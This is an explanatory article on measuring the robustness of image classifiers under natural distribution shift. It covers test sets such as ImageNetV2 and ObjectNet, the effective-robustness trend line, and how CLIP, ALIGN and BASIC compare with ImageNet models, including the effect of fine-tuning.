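# Effective robustness of CLIP and large-scale pretraining under natural distribution shift

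## How robustness to new images is measured

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "teapot" or "lighthouse". Researchers train it on labelled images and then measure how often it picks the right class for images outside the training set. This is its in-distribution accuracy if the test images come from the same source as the training images, and its out-of-distribution accuracy if they come from another source or were collected by different rules. Out-of-distribution accuracy is usually lower, and a classifier is loosely called robust if the drop is small. For most of the 2010s, the field trained and tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP kept far more of its accuracy on unfamiliar images than researchers would have predicted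 from earlier ImageNet models. That comparison depends on a particular method of prediction, which researchers had developed over the previous two years.

The method grew out of a dispute over how good image classifiers were. Networks had begun to make fewer errors on ImageNet than human annotators, and *OOWL500* (2021), a paper on collecting object images by drone, notes claims of superhuman object recognition in both technical and popular writing. Critics pointed to errors that no person would make. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a typical one, in which a network changes its answer when the same object appears in new surroundings. Accuracy also fell on ordinary images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and matched the original as closely as they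 could. The accuracy of a broad range of deep networks still fell by 4% to 10%, and they called the published accuracy numbers "brittle".

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the usual test but fails elsewhere. If nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, a network can identify cows by the green at the bottom of the picture, and a test set from the same source will not expose the mistake. They saw related problems in comparative psychology and education, so shortcut learning may not be unique to machines. The diagnosis is plausible, but it does not establish how much of a given network's accuracy comes from shortcuts, or whether later networks will rely on them less. To find out, researchers needed test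 sets that differ from ImageNet in known ways and a rule for comparing models across them.

### The test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a distribution shift natural if the test images are unmodified pictures. They call it synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness, for instance by adding noise, simulating fog, or computing an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern of pixel changes that causes an error. A program can apply synthetic shifts exactly and easily to any image. Natural shifts are closer to what happens when a classifier is in use, but people have to find the pictures and check the labels. By this definition, a pencil sketch of a lighthouse is a natural shift, although it looks much less like an ImageNet photograph than a slightly blurred photograph does.

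ImageNetV2 is the test set closest to ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's own test images as exactly as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr, kept images from about the same period as ImageNet's, and showed them in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had to pick the images that contained the target class and avoid drawings and paintings, as ImageNet's original annotators had to. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it was its selection frequency. The team then chose 10,000 images, ten per class, so that their selection frequencies resembled those of the original test images.

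They also drew two easier sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set than on the original test images. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the ten most-picked images per class. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs. Changing a detail of the selection rule therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points. This is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 network that made deep learning popular in vision) and networks of similar accuracy.

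ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R use images other than ordinary photographs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, were concerned that networks rely too much on texture, which people consider superficial, and too little on the overall structure of an image. They built ImageNet-Sketch from sketch-like images, which keep an object's outline but lose most of its colour and texture. It has the same classes as the ImageNet test set and is similar in size. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of the ImageNet test images correctly, but *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) lists its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch as only 10% to 12%.

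ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, paintings, graphics and other stylised pictures, called renditions, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon" and had Mechanical Turk workers keep the images that fitted. They chose the classes partly by how many renditions were available, since strawberries have many and radiators few. They also wanted wrong answers to be plainly wrong, so they avoided asking annotators to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Because of ImageNet's instruction against drawings and paintings, a network trained only on ImageNet has seen few renditions, apart from those in a handful of classes such as triceratops, but a network trained on the web may have seen many.

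In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from images that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. They gathered labelled pictures from the wildlife site iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, then deleted every picture that ResNet-50 got right and every picture for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly images, 8,925 remained. The final set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). Other networks misclassify these images too, but the choice of ResNet-50 as the filter affects their scores. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones gain at least 8 points there for every point they gain on ImageNet. A plot of the results bends at exactly ResNet-50's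 accuracy, so a low score reflects resemblance to ResNet-50 as well as a lack of robustness.

ObjectNet is designed to avoid the habits of photographers, who tend to show a chair upright and in a room. Its creators crowd-sourced new pictures and controlled the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. The set has 50,000 images in 313 categories. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 113 of these categories also occur in ImageNet, with 18,574 images between them, and leading networks score 40% to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The licence forbids tuning a model on the images. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the drop combines failures to find the object with failures to recognise it, because many of the pictures are cluttered scenes with several objects. The objection has some merit, but Taori and colleagues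 note that a substantial drop remained in Borji's own reanalysis.

Videos provide another kind of shift. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, so a good classifier should give them the same answer. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, tested networks on frames from YouTube-BB, a set of YouTube clips with labelled objects. The further apart two frames were in time, the less likely a network was to classify both correctly. Vaishaal Shankar and others made two stricter test sets, YTBB-Robust from YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid-Robust from ImageNet-Vid, ImageNet's video collection. They are small, with 2,530 and 1,109 images respectively, and their classes are broad groups of ImageNet classes. On both sets, Taori and colleagues measure accuracy on one "anchor" frame per clip, which shows how well a network classifies video stills. They also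 check up to 20 similar-looking frames around the anchor and count the network wrong if it fails on any of them, which shows how steady its answers are.

### A straight line through very different models

Recht and colleagues ran at least 65 classifiers on ImageNetV2, and all of them lost accuracy. The classifiers ranged from Fisher vectors, which predate deep networks on ImageNet, to the best networks of 2018.

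| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 (batch-normalised) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The best network's top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's first five guesses, fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had reached 89% on the original images, so the drop was equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

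The drop in accuracy does not seem to come from overuse of the test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet images for years, which can make a model fit those images and little else. If that had caused the drop, the latest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than older networks, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that their test would have missed the effect if overuse had caused the same drop in every model. Chance could not explain the drop either, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, though perhaps only for networks. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the original images and on the new ones that were hardest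 for networks.

The experiment was useful for later work because its results followed a regular pattern. To a good approximation, a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 1.11 times its accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2 points, whatever the architecture. The formula cannot be exactly right, because it predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18% on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by stretching both axes near 0% and 100%, and later studies did the same.

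### The trend line and effective robustness

A common way to stretch the axis is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Its inverse is called expit and turns the result back into an accuracy. To set the baseline, Taori and colleagues collect standard models, meaning those that have trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and have no feature meant to make them robust. They convert the models' accuracies to logits and fit a straight line. For a model with accuracy x on ImageNet, this ImageNet trend line predicts an accuracy on the shifted test set of

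β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where the fit supplies the slope w and the offset b. The effective robustness of a model f is its actual accuracy on the shifted set minus the predicted one:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set. If the shifted set covers only some ImageNet classes, acc₁ is measured on only those classes. The line is straight on the logit scale, but effective robustness is a difference between ordinary accuracies, so it is given in percentage points. Each shifted set has its own line, but one can also fit a single line to the average over several sets, as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) does.

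In an invented example, the line has a slope of 1 and predicts 63% accuracy on the shifted set for a model with 75% on ImageNet. The odds of a right answer are then 3 to 1 on ImageNet and about 1.7 to 1 on the shifted set. The shift multiplies the odds by about 0.57, and because the slope is 1, it does so for every model on the line. A model on the line with 85% on ImageNet has odds of about 5.7 to 1 there and about 3.2 to 1 on the shifted set, or 76% accuracy. This model loses about 9 points between the two tests instead of 12, but it has no effective robustness, because 76% is what the line predicts for any standard model with 85% on ImageNet. A model with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of +6 points, because the line predicts 63%.

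The 85% model is still the better one to use on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore keep a second measure, relative robustness, for gains in shifted accuracy whether or not the line predicts them. If someone changes a model f into a model f′ in the hope of making it more robust, the relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Effective robustness can be misleading on its own because, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*, a model can rise above the line by sometimes answering at random. If the invented model with 75% and 63% guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half of the images, its accuracies fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. The line predicts only 25.4% for a model with 37.5% on ImageNet, so the guessing model also has an effective robustness of +6 points. Its relative robustness, however, is about −31. A worthwhile change must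 have both effective and relative robustness above zero.

### Which models leave the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a feature meant to add robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet (these add up to 194, not 204). The line fits the standard models well. Its r², the share of variation it accounts for, is 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It is 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

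Most attempts to add robustness left the models on the line that predicts accuracy under shift from standard accuracy. Researchers had tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with adversarial perturbations, data augmentation, in which it learns from distorted or recombined copies of its training images, and changes to the architecture such as smoothing filters. Many of these methods improve robustness to synthetic shifts, as their inventors claimed. Training a ResNet-50 with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raises its average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%. On ImageNetV2, the model-by-model figures of Taori and colleagues show that the same change raises its effective robustness from −0.8 points to −0.1. Their results give little support for using synthetic tests in place of natural ones. Across all the non-standard models, effective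 robustness on ImageNetV2 has a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

One exception was adversarial training, which makes networks' answers steadier across video frames and gave an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But it also lowers accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the same test, so the untreated network remained the better choice. Several interventions did help on ImageNet-R. A larger network with DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points above the line, and one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above it and also gained 5.7 points of relative robustness. The interventions therefore failed more on photographs than on renditions.

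Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several natural shifts at once. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the line. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points above it, and EfficientNet-L2, which used a Google collection of 300 million images, scored 1.1 above. These gains are small for so much data. In the best case, the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. A large dataset also did not guarantee a gain, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images scored 0.2 points below the line.

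On ImageNet-R the gains from extra data were far larger, up to 29.1 points, but Taori and colleagues cautioned that the extra images might themselves contain renditions, in which case ImageNet-R would no longer test the models on anything new. They asked the builders of the Instagram dataset for more information but had no estimate of the share of renditions when they published. Some models trained on extra data showed no gain on ImageNet-R, including several trained on 100 million Flickr images.

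Miller and colleagues then tested how widely this pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, and plotted accuracy before and after many different shifts. They scaled both axes with the probit, which is similar to the logit but based on the normal distribution. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2 the line had an R² of 0.996 over 219 models, and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of its test set, 0.997 over 1,060 models. Satellite photographs from later years and different regions gave 0.984. Changing the architecture, training time or settings of the training algorithm moved models along the line but not away from it. Older theory gives no reason to expect this. It limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, given how different the two kinds of image are, but a model could fall anywhere within that limit. On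 some shifts the accuracies do not follow a line, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data can even make the correlation negative.

### Why a smaller training set moves a model along the line

More training data does not necessarily make a model more robust. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the full training set. Networks trained on smaller subsets were less accurate on both the original and the new test images, but they stayed on the same line as those trained on all the data (R² = 0.99). The same happened on four other pairs of training and test data. For ImageNet, Taori and colleagues count ResNet-50 networks trained on a half, a quarter and as little as one thirty-second of the images among their standard models, so these networks help to define the line.

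A small model by Recht and colleagues shows how this can come about. Give every image a difficulty, and let the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Give every classifier a single number s for its skill. Let the probability that it gets an image of difficulty t right be Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: near 1 for an easy image, near 0 for a very hard one. Averaging over the whole test set gives

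accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit is the inverse of Φ, so on the probit scale accuracy is a linear function of skill s for both the old and the new test set, each with its own μ and σ. Eliminating s from the two equations shows that, on this scale, accuracy on the new set is a linear function of accuracy on the old, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and offset (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the slope is 1, as in the invented example above.

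Training the classifier on a random tenth of its data lowers its skill s. The slope and offset don't change, because they depend only on the difficulty of the test images, which stays the same. Both accuracies therefore fall together, and the classifier moves down the line. To rise above the line, a classifier would have to do better on the new images than its skill on the old ones implies. A random subset doesn't help with that, because it contains the same kinds of images in the same proportions. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this model as the true explanation. A single number for skill is too simple, because a network can be good at photographs and bad at sketches.

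Miller and colleagues prove a similar result without assigning skills or difficulties. In their setting the data form two round Gaussian clouds in a space of d dimensions, one for each class. The shift multiplies the distance of the clouds from the origin by α and their spread by γ, and it also moves them in a random direction. Take any linear classifier that depends only on the original training data. With high probability its two accuracies satisfy

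Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The size of the training set appears nowhere in this formula. What the proof needs is that the classifier be independent of the random direction, and a classifier that has learned only from the original data is independent of it, however much of that data it has had.

Data from another source can break this condition because they may carry information about the direction of the shift. A pretrained model can then end up above the line, as Miller and colleagues note, but this does not always happen. When they took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or satellite photographs, the networks moved up the same line. On pictures from wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line from networks without pretraining. One conjecture is that training on ImageNet's photographs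 helps a network handle varied camera angles. This would help with a wildlife camera in a new place but be of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. On this account, a model gains effective robustness when its training data contain something relevant to the shift that ImageNet lacks. CLIP, which landed far above the ImageNet line in 2021, had been trained on images that were not in ImageNet.

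## CLIP's 2021 results on seven shifted test sets

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) saw it as a chance to investigate why the image classifiers of the 2010s did so badly outside ImageNet. Most studies of those failures had looked only at models trained on ImageNet, so the cause could be deep learning, ImageNet or some combination of the two. CLIP can sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes without having trained on ImageNet's labelled images, so training on them could not explain its failures.

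### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, unlike an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which ends in a layer with one output per class. It consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained several versions, some with a ResNet as the image encoder and others with a vision transformer, a newer architecture that needed about a third of the computing power for the same result. The text encoder is also a transformer.

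At each training step, CLIP's encoders receive 32,768 images and their texts, and the model is trained to match each image with its own text. Training made 32 passes through the dataset, or about 390,000 steps. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, the team first tried training a network to produce the text from the image, but in small and medium-sized experiments, matching was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP minimises the same loss as ConVIRT, an earlier model for medical images.

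Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, write out this contrastive loss. Let uᵢ be the vector of the i-th image in a batch of N pairs and vⱼ the vector of the j-th text, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing it by a number T, the temperature, gives a score for every combination of image and text:

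sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / T

The scores form a square table, with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss has one part for the rows and one for the columns:

L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

L_text = −(1/N) Σⱼ ln( exp(sⱼⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

L = (L_image + L_text) / 2

The fraction inside each logarithm is a probability. In L_image it is the probability CLIP assigns to the right text for a given image, and in L_text the probability it assigns to the right image for a given text. A lower temperature spreads the scores out and makes these probabilities more extreme.

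Take an invented batch of three pairs, with these scores partway through training:

| | "teapot" caption | "lighthouse" caption | "sailing boat" caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a teapot | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Photo of a lighthouse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Photo of a sailing boat | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, the exponentials of the scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the right caption for the teapot has a probability of 20.1/23.8, or 84%. The right caption for the lighthouse has a probability of 67%. The photo of the boat has a higher score with the lighthouse caption than with its own, perhaps because both pictures show the sea, and the right caption has a probability of only 26%. The image loss is the average of −ln 0.84, −ln 0.67 and −ln 0.26, or about 0.64.

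The same mistake also affects the columns. The lighthouse caption scores equally with two photos, so the correct photo gets a probability of only 47%. The boat caption also has two equal scores, so its correct photo gets 47% too, while the teapot caption's gets 84%. The text loss is therefore about 0.56, and the total loss is about 0.60. A model that could not tell the pairs apart would give each option a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

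Training adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower the total loss. Suppose the boat photo's score with its own caption rises from 2 to 4, and its score with the lighthouse caption falls from 3 to 1. The right caption then has a probability of 94%, and the total loss drops to 0.20. For this, the encoders need a feature that separates boats from lighthouses, which the sea does not. In a real batch, every image comes with 32,767 wrong texts, some of which are bound to be similar to the right one. OpenAI's intuition was that a network can succeed at this only by learning to recognise a wide variety of things and connect them with their names.

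### Turning class names into a classifier

After training, CLIP can classify images by the same kind of matching. A developer puts each class name into a prompt template, such as "a photo of a ___", and the text encoder turns the sentence for each class k into a vector wₖ. For a test image with vector u, CLIP predicts the class for which u · wₖ is largest. This is equivalent to one row of the table above, with class descriptions in place of captions. It is also a linear classifier, like the last layer of an ordinary network, except that its weights come from the text encoder and not from labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification, meaning that the classifier has not been trained on the test's own labelled images.

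A template can clarify an ambiguous word, as in "a photo of a crane, a type of bird". Developers can also average the vectors that several templates produce for each class. OpenAI warned that CLIP is sensitive to wording and sometimes needs trial and error to perform well. The choice of classes also matters, because CLIP can only pick from the class names it is given. In one test, OpenAI gave CLIP photos of faces and labels that included "criminal" and "animal". CLIP assigned these offensive labels to about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under. When OpenAI added "child" to the list, the figure dropped to about 8.7%.

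The best CLIP model classifies 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly in this way. In 2016, a team at Facebook's AI laboratory reached 11.5% with a network that learned from the titles, descriptions and tags of 30 million Flickr photos.

Calling CLIP "zero-shot" can be misleading, because in older research the term meant recognising classes for which a model had no training data. Pham and colleagues point out that CLIP does not meet this definition, since a web image of a golden retriever may well come from a file called "my_golden_retriever.jpg". CLIP has probably seen many labelled golden retrievers, although nobody labelled them for ImageNet. OpenAI also did not develop CLIP in complete isolation from its benchmarks. In slides for the 2021 ICML conference, Radford and colleagues list the use of large validation sets for prompt engineering among the model's limitations. Choosing the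 prompt wording that works best on labelled images uses information from those images. But wording tuned to ImageNet should help most on ImageNet, so it does not readily explain unusually high accuracy on other test sets.

### How much of the gap closed

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with earlier models on seven of the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had studied: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. For each model, they plotted average accuracy on the seven sets against average accuracy on the corresponding ImageNet classes. For the video sets, they averaged the anchor-frame score and the stricter score. By these measures, ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network, makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet.

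All the zero-shot CLIP models landed far above the ImageNet trend line. Radford and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction of the "robustness gap", the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy under shift, by up to 75%. This figure is closely related to effective robustness. A standard model with ImageNet accuracy acc₁ has a gap of acc₁ − β(acc₁), where β is the trend line's prediction. If a model f beats that prediction by ρ(f) points, its gap is smaller by the same amount, so the share of the gap that disappears is

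ρ(f) / (acc₁(f) − β(acc₁(f)))

The paper also compares the best CLIP model, a large vision transformer, with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. It gives scores for five of the seven sets, leaving out the two video sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
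| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

On average, CLIP is 41.2 points ahead of ResNet-101 on the five shifted sets. No model in the earlier study by Taori and colleagues had shown large gains across so many kinds of image. CLIP's lead varies widely, and the largest, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network, so it was always likely to fail there. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average lead is 32.9 points. CLIP may do better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch simply because its training data included more pictures like those, which are common on the web but rare in ImageNet.

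The result on ObjectNet is harder to explain in this way, since its photographs were taken for the test. On ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet, CLIP's lead is only 5.8 points. That is still large by earlier standards, nearly three times the gain of the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes.

The share of the gap that CLIP closes also differs from test to test. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 classes, so one can calculate it directly, using the ResNet-101 in place of the trend line. The gap shrinks from 11.9 points to 6.1 on ImageNetV2, or by 49%, and from 51.0 to 16.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, or by 69%. The same subtraction makes no sense for ImageNet-R because it covers only 200 classes, which are easier to tell apart, and CLIP does better on it than on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues therefore use matching subsets of ImageNet for the overall comparison.

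Radford and colleagues call a model with equal accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets an "ideal robust model". This standard assumes that the test sets are equally hard, but accuracy on one of them, ImageNetV2, had depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues selected its photographs. Part of CLIP's remaining gap may therefore reflect harder images, and even a perfectly robust model would not close that part. Comparing CLIP with a ResNet-101 avoids this problem because both models are tested on the same images.

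### Class names written for each test

An ImageNet model can only predict ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which do not always match the categories in a shifted test set. The mismatch is greatest for the two video sets, whose categories are broad. Taori and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes that belong under each category and used the highest score in the group. The match is still crude for some categories. YouTube-BB has a "person" class, but the only ImageNet classes that belong under it are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. To classify an image of someone washing dishes correctly, a model must score one of these three classes above those grouped under the other categories.

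CLIP does not need this workaround, because a developer can write the word "person" into the template. When Radford and colleagues built a separate classifier for each test set from its own class names, CLIP's average effective robustness rose by about 5 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the two video test sets, with accuracy rising by 26.9 points on YouTube-BB and 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on ObjectNet, where its creators' class names apparently work slightly better than ImageNet's, and did not change on the other four sets, for an average gain of 5.4 points across all seven.

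The gain is useful in practice, since people who use a classifier rarely want exactly ImageNet's categories. But it is little evidence of how well CLIP handles unfamiliar images, because the image encoder is the same in both cases and only the list of possible answers has improved. Of the five shifted sets in the table above, only ObjectNet could have benefited from custom names, by at most 2.3 of its 39.7 points.

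### ALIGN and BASIC

Google soon obtained similar results. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained ALIGN with the same kind of loss as CLIP on 1.8 billion web images and their alt texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. OpenAI had started its collection from a list of common visual concepts in English Wikipedia, whereas Google used web data with little curation, applying simple filters and removing near-copies of test images. Google also used different encoders, an EfficientNet for images and the language model BERT for text.

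Pham and colleagues enlarged ALIGN's dataset to 6.6 billion image-text pairs, more than 16 times as many as CLIP had. They used it to train BASIC, a model with 3 billion weights, in batches of 65,536 pairs. Like CLIP and ALIGN, BASIC was trained without labelled ImageNet images. Pham and colleagues report the accuracies below. Their figure for CLIP on ImageNet-A is 0.1 percentage points higher than OpenAI's.

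| Test set | CLIP | ALIGN | BASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.4% | 85.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 64.8% | 76.1% |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.8% | 85.6% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.7% | 75.0% | 84.1% |

ALIGN has nearly the same accuracy as CLIP on ImageNet and stays within 5 points of it on every shifted set, although a different company built it with different data and encoders. The robustness was therefore not specific to CLIP's dataset or architecture.

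BASIC scores higher than CLIP and ALIGN on every test, but more accurate models usually do, so this doesn't show that it is further above the trend line. For ImageNetV2, the linear formula of Recht and colleagues gives a rough estimate. It predicts 64.4% for CLIP, 64.6% for ALIGN and 74.9% for BASIC, and the actual scores are 5.7, 5.5 and 5.7 points higher. BASIC's figure is the least certain because BASIC is more accurate than any of the models behind the formula. Still, on this test, its much larger model and dataset seem to have increased relative robustness but not effective robustness.

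### The explanations that OpenAI left open

Radford and colleagues expected this result because a network can learn spurious patterns peculiar to its training set. If lemons usually lay on blue plates in ImageNet but not elsewhere, a network trained on ImageNet could recognise lemons by the plates and would fail where the plates were missing. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so it could not learn this pattern. It has to recognise lemons by features that hold across the web, which are more likely to hold in another test set too.

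"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" notes in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious patterns that its own training data share with the test. If cows stand on grass in most web photographs too, CLIP could learn the same shortcut as an ImageNet model, and this would raise its score on any test with cows on grass. High accuracy on the seven test sets therefore shows that CLIP depends less on ImageNet's peculiarities, but not that it has stopped using shortcuts.

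OpenAI put the argument more boldly in its announcement, comparing ImageNet models to a student who studies only past years' exam questions and saying that CLIP cannot "cheat" in this way. Radford and colleagues were more careful in the paper, where they wrote that their results do not necessarily mean that supervised training on ImageNet causes the gap. CLIP also differs from earlier models in its large and varied dataset and in learning from natural language, and either could make a model more robust whether or not it is later trained on ImageNet. In a first attempt to separate these explanations, they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet's training images, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. They had no confident explanation for this result.

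Earlier networks trained on Instagram images had stayed much closer than CLIP to the trend line on ImageNetV2, so a large number of web images is not enough to produce CLIP's gain. But those networks had learned from hashtags instead of full texts, and their builders had fine-tuned them on ImageNet before release, as was usual at the time. Either difference might account for the smaller gain. Radford and colleagues therefore asked the teams behind the Instagram networks and two other families of large pretrained models to test whether their models had also been more robust before fine-tuning.

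## What fine-tuning does to CLIP's robustness

People who use CLIP for a particular task often have their own labelled images, and further training on those images makes CLIP more accurate on that task. In a simple case, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet. This classifier, called a linear probe, replaces the class vectors from CLIP's text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell slightly.

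*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists the scores for five of the seven sets. The change on the two video sets was insignificant.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
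| ObjectNet (ImageNet's class names) | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |

Only ImageNetV2, a near copy of ImageNet, shows a gain, and even there the linear probe lost its effective robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues give the ImageNetV2 trend line a slope of 0.9225 and an offset of −0.4896 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). The line predicts 64.2% for an ordinary ImageNet model with zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP scores 5.9 points higher. For an ordinary model with the linear probe's ImageNet accuracy, it predicts 75.8%, and the probe scores only 0.1 points higher.

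Radford and colleagues also fitted probes to between 1 and 128 labelled images per class. These few-shot probes were more robust than existing ImageNet models, but their advantage shrank as more labels raised their ImageNet accuracy, and it was mostly gone with the full training set. They were clearly less robust than zero-shot CLIP at the same ImageNet accuracy.

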